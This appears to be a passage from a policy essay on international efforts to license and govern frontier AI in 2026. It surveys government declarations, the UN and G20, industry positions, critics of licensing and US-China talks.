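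By 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not. The signatories could still do much as customers, or in the position of state B. But apart from the EU, which can order a model off its own market, they have little power over the leading developers.

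Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal site Just Security, that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their claim is more optimistic than the record of verification so far supports, but such constraints are a reasonable aim for large training runs.

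Belfield would combine gradual national licensing, the chip agreement, and an international agency that would monitor regulators and help countries share in the benefits of AI. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, and he wrote in 2024, when development was slower. The early steps are still worth taking, but the later ones may come after the models they were meant to control.

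### Who prefers national rules, or no licences

The American government opposes new international institutions for AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official set out this position before a G20 ministers' meeting in September. According to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026), the United States again rejected international controls at the Security Council three weeks later, while China called for shared global governance.

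There is a good case for relying on national rules. A legislature can change its own law in months, while an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety needs ratification by three-quarters of the parties. Countries that try different rules can learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a mistake in a global rule affects everyone. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, so a strict American law would do more for safety than a treaty signed by 100 countries that don't develop frontier AI. But the United States has not passed such a law, and if it did, people elsewhere would have no say in how much risk it accepted on their behalf.

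Some companies want a larger role for industry. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry practices developed alongside government oversight, partly because those practices change quickly. The companies have a point, since engineers can update a test in a week. But companies that write their own standards will find it hard to include one that most of them would fail.

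Other critics reject licensing itself. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licences would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the best models, leaving ordinary people with weaker tools than companies and governments. Licensing would also favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and already know the officials. An international licensing body would make this worse by extending the same privileges worldwide. Bengio also names the concentration of power as one of his three main threats, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether licences would increase it.

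Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from AI instead of trying to control who has it. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its software is better protected against any hacker, including one using stolen weights or an unlicensed foreign model, which licensing cannot protect against. Governments should build this resilience whatever they decide about licences, and they can do so without an agreement with a rival country.

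Resilience does less against a model that its developer cannot control, or one that helps someone make a new disease, where defenders may have only one chance. Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing before the break-ins of 2026. Those incidents strengthened the case for checking what developers do internally, but they don't prove that licensing is the best way to do it. Legally requiring developers to admit inspectors and pay for damage might achieve much the same, while giving officials less power to choose who may compete.

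### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United Nations has given AI more attention, but by early December no UN body could license a model or inspect a developer. In July all UN members met in Geneva for the first time specifically to discuss governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the Security Council in September Altman asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents. Amodei proposed a system for verifying what states promise and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

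China has supported a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose stated aims are cooperation and global governance. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that its founding members include Russia, Brazil and ten African countries. If the organisation and the Western governments wrote separate safety standards, a developer could choose the easier set, and reviewers from one group might not trust licences issued in the other.

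The most detailed new commitments are in the Paris Declaration of 9 November. Britain, France and Japan, which had not joined the September call, signed it along with Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China and Google did not sign.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation throughout a model's life. Developers promise to be able to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. These commitments are close to national regulation with outside checks, but they include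 no licences, penalties or review of the regulators. Signatories could add a review of regulators among themselves without waiting for anyone else.

The G20 has been less ambitious. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes the principles G20 ministers agreed in September as policies to speed up innovation, investment and growth. The leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Kommersant, *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану*, 2026), and Britain then takes over the presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that global standards for regulating AI will be the theme of the Manchester summit in November 2027. Burnham admits that finding rules that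 both the United States and China accept will not be easy. If new models keep appearing at the pace of 2026, several generations will be out before he can try to conclude a deal in Manchester.

The United States and China have made some progress. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary on one specific point, that humans should always take part in military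 decisions that use AI.

At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if Trump objects mainly to a global body and not to a bargain with China. An adviser who wants to involve both countries should therefore start with steps the two could take between themselves, such as exchanging incident reports and later checking each other's largest data centres. Neither country has promised to license its developers or to let the other examine how it regulates them.
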